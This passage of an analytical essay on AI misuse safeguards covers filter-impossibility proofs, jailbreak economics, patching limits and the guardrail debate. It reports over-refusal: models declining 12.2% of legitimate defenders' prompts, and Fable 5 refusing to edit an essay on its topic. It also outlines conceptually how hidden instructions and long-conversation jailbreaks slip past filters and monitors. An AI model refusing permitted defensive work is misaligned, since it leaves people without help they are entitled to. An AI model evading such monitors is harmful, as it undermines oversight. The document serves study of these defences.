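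None of these arguments measures how hard a filter is to beat. A proof that no filter is perfect applies equally to one that takes ten minutes to beat and one that takes ten years. Glukhov and colleagues themselves say that machine-learning filters can make attacks harder. They wanted developers to treat misuse as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which is roughly what developers did.

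In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) came closer to addressing how much computation a filter needs. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, someone could build a language model that solves them and follows harmful instructions hidden inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish requests containing these instructions from harmless ones, because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzles.

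The result is relevant because developers want filters that use much less compute than the model. But Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, and nobody has shown that commercial models behave like it. The proof also covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Probes read those internals and still use little compute, so if anything the result supports using them.

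Two observations suggest that harm is often easier to detect in practice than in these proofs. Gleave said that even after a successful jailbreak, it is hard to stop a model from spelling out the harmful plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor can read it. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly every attempt once the task had gone on long enough. Hidden harm therefore explains jailbreaks that use short or divided requests better than it explains those that get a model to carry out a whole attack.

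### Strictness costs revenue and trust

Developers could stop more attacks by blocking more requests, as they do in biology. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system classified the question as biology and passed it to a weaker model. This is annoying, but few customers pay for a frontier model to answer questions like that.

Gleave argued that this approach can't work for cyber. Writing a rootkit (malware that hides deep inside an operating system) is similar to writing a driver (software that lets the operating system control hardware). AI developers also make much of their money from coding agents. A classifier strict enough to stop every rootkit would probably interrupt many paying programmers.

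The developer loses the sale when it blocks a legitimate customer, but other people suffer most of the damage when it misses an attacker. Suppose a stricter classifier would prevent $100 million of damage a year and cost the developer $20 million in lost sales. Society would gain, but the developer would lose money unless lawsuits, regulators or a damaged reputation made it bear some of the cost of attacks.

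If revenue matters this much, we would expect a company's cyber safeguards to be weaker than its biology safeguards, even after accounting for biology's head start. Most of the evidence supports this. For example, OpenAI's monitor catches a smaller share of dangerous cyber material than of dangerous biology material. We would also expect companies to face pressure to block less after a launch. Fable 5.2 did block far fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic does not attribute any loss of robustness to the change.

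Defenders can also lose trust in strict safeguards. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to break into) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis.

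Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. People may mention authorisation more often when they ask for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues also reworded refused prompts to remove it. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer on a second try anyway. But an effect is plausible, because attackers often falsely claim to be authorised.

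The study's three models came out in 2024, so these percentages don't describe current ones, but the problem has continued. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim could not get OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to help analyse the attack, according to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A security team that has had this experience during an emergency may well plan to use an open-weight model next time.

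Revenue doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks persist. Anthropic gave Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin only months after what Hughes and colleagues describe as the mass adoption of Claude for coding, which a company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to do. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also easy to jailbreak for requests about chemical and nuclear weapons, even though such requests can't bring in much money. Gleave guessed that nobody had ever made those subjects a top priority.

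### Companies invest unevenly, and no rule sets a floor

FAR.AI attributes the large differences between companies mainly to effort, writing in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology."

Much of the knowledge needed to build safeguards is public, but Gleave estimated that they still take about a year of testing and revision before they are ready for a public model. Gleave also said that the teams responsible are often short of staff.

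Developers could shorten that year by sharing their examples of requests that a model should refuse, but no company has a strong reason to share first. Gleave thought that companies in the same country could do this privately with little downside, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. He thought they could even publish many of the cyber examples, because people already know which techniques are offensive.

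Weak safeguards at one company also reduce the benefit of stronger safeguards at another. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, and finding a jailbreak costs $10,000 for one and $300 for the other. A sensible attacker will choose the second. If the first company doubles its figure to $20,000, the attacker still spends $300, whereas raising the second company's figure to $5,000 would make the attacker spend nearly 17 times as much. The most useful improvement is therefore to the weaker safeguards, at the company that has shown less interest in improving them.

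Attackers compare models. Hughes and colleagues report that forum users told one another that DeepSeek's models had lighter safeguards than American ones. But the example above applies only to abilities that both models have.

A numerical legal minimum, which none of the main laws sets, would address this directly. It would probably most affect developers whose models can be broken with public jailbreaks. It would affect the leaders less, because uneven investment doesn't explain their remaining weaknesses. Gleave said that all the developers were motivated to solve the problem in cyber, partly because the US government was watching, but that major jailbreaks remained.

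### Fixes cover the attacks that developers know about

A repair that stops a reported jailbreak, like Anthropic's in June 2026, may do little about the next one.

Image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for instance, cats or dogs, have a similar problem. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier choose the wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that even where classifiers were more accurate than people, an attacker could often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing.

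At least researchers could say exactly what they wanted from an image classifier f. One common version is:

f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d that alters no pixel by more than 8/255

Here x is the original picture, and 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to white. The label should stay the same whatever change the attacker makes within that limit. An attacker can search for the worst change automatically, and a defender can run the same search and train the model on the results.

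Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved, and that many proposed defences looked good only because researchers had tested them poorly. They argue that language models are harder to secure because no formula defines a harmful answer and the attacker may type anything, with no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Automated searches also work less well on text, and the best attacks often come from people. A defender therefore can't generate the worst cases and train on them, and has to rely heavily on attacks already found.

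Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so this isn't simply criticism from outsiders who underestimate the developers' work.

Repairing many jailbreaks may barely slow the next tester. Suppose 1,000 different jailbreaks would work on a model. Testers report ten, and each repair also blocks nine related ones. That removes 100 and leaves 900, so a tester who searches at random will need only about 11% longer to find the next one. To make the search take ten times as long, the developer would have to remove 900 of the 1,000.

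The possibilities also multiply as conversations get longer. If a conversation can go in ten directions at each turn, there are 100,000 possible conversations of five turns and 10^20 of twenty turns. Gleave said that developers train mostly on shorter conversations because long ones are expensive, and that covering the long ones adequately is very difficult.

If repairs are as narrow as this suggests, the time testers need to find a jailbreak should hardly change between rounds. That seems to fit AISI's testing of GPT-5.6, in which AISI often needed only hours even though OpenAI made repairs between rounds.

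The fortyfold increase in the time AISI needed to break biology safeguards is strong evidence that developers can do more than patch reported attacks, since extra layers of defence can also stop unreported ones. But Davies said that attacks also become more sophisticated as defences improve.

Patching may also help more than the invented example suggests. Gleave compared jailbreaks to zero-days. An attacker can use one quietly against a few targets, but large-scale use is likely to attract attention, and then the developer fixes it. Developers can retrain a separate classifier quickly and cheaply, even though retraining the main model is slow. So a jailbreak that took weeks to find may soon stop working, and the attacker then has to find another.

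Gleave has spent a decade on problems like adversarial images and long doubted that anybody would solve them. He has since become more optimistic about stopping jailbreaks that extract detailed help over a long conversation. An image attack has to change only one label, and the alteration to the image can look like random noise. A jailbreak of this kind has to get the model to understand a harmful request and keep working on it for thousands of words without the model or a separate monitor reacting, which gives the developer many chances to notice.

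Gleave is less optimistic about dual-use requests, because a developer that answers many of them will inevitably help some criminals. His reasons for hope therefore apply least to cyber, where much useful work is dual use.

### Whether the guardrails are worth having

Some security experts think that safeguards mostly get in the way of defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* (July 2026), Katie Moussouris argued that attackers had carried on with other capable models, while defenders now had to cope with a stricter Fable 5. She also argued that most of the organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos.

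Her warning is based on the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. As a result, browsers and websites used weaker encryption, which made it easy for attackers to steal data. She fears that controls on AI models will leave similar damage behind.

The comparison is good in that both controls restricted many harmless users while determined opponents had alternatives. But unlike a working exploit, encryption is mainly protective. Weak encryption also exposed everyone who relied on it, while a programmer who triggers Fable 5's classifier still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is a real but usually smaller loss.

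Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, goes further and calls all attempts at control "futile", including limits on who can use a model, export controls and pauses in research. The Czech company Aisle had used a smaller model and better software around it to reproduce Mythos's results in finding flaws. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that he considered a rival to the American ones. He thought any American lead was only a few months.

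He also worries that as models improve, attackers will use new ones against software that older ones wrote, so defenders need the best models available. Fable 5 had refused to edit his essay because of its subject and passed it to a weaker model.

Schneier is probably right that no safeguard on an American model will stop a well-funded attacker for long. Slowing attackers down can still help, since defenders can use even a few months' lead to repair flaws.

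FAR.AI and the developers think the safeguards discourage most attackers by making attacks harder. According to FAR.AI, an attacker whose request fails will try other models, and may find a weak one, settle for something less harmful, or attract the attention of a security team. Better safeguards make the last two outcomes more likely. Gleave thinks a universal jailbreak of the best-protected models now takes an expert some weeks, which would put off many criminals but not a determined government.

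Most of the people making these arguments build the safeguards, test them professionally or work in security. The study by Hughes and colleagues is useful partly because it is independent of the developers. They examined discussions about AI from November 2022 to July 2026, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels.

The researchers expected to be critical of the AI companies and were surprised to find "compelling evidence" that guardrails slow down beginners. Early jailbreaks had worked well, but from late 2024 forum users complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted no more than a week. Many users turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower, less capable and demanding to run.

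This supports the idea that safeguards deter people, but it doesn't show that they prevented much harm. Hughes and colleagues also found that beginners got little help with hacking from AI, even with a jailbroken model. Ready-made attack tools were usually easier to use. Experienced criminals mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, which needs no jailbreak. The safeguards may therefore have been most effective against people who posed little danger anyway.

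The forums in the study were open to anyone, so the results provide little evidence about closed groups or government hackers. Anyone with a valuable jailbreak also has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful method would normally lead to a market in tools or services, and they found no sign of one. They accept that guardrails can't deter motivated attackers and recommend them as one measure among several. Their data stop around when Kimi K3 appeared, so the complaints about open-weight models may already be out of date.

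Rescorla (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He considers guardrails "modestly effective" for models that run on the developer's computers, but thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open-weight models. At best, guardrails will force those users to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. He therefore wants governments to focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

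The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Moussouris wants to remove only the guardrails that are most likely to obstruct defenders or that greatly increase computing costs. Gleave thinks that refusing all dual-use requests would be a mistake, and that hospitals which now take more than a year to update their systems will have to do it within days. They disagree mainly about how much legitimate work a developer should block to slow an attacker down. Developers could help settle this by publishing how many harmless cyber requests they block and how often blocked attackers give up, but so far they have released very little of this information.
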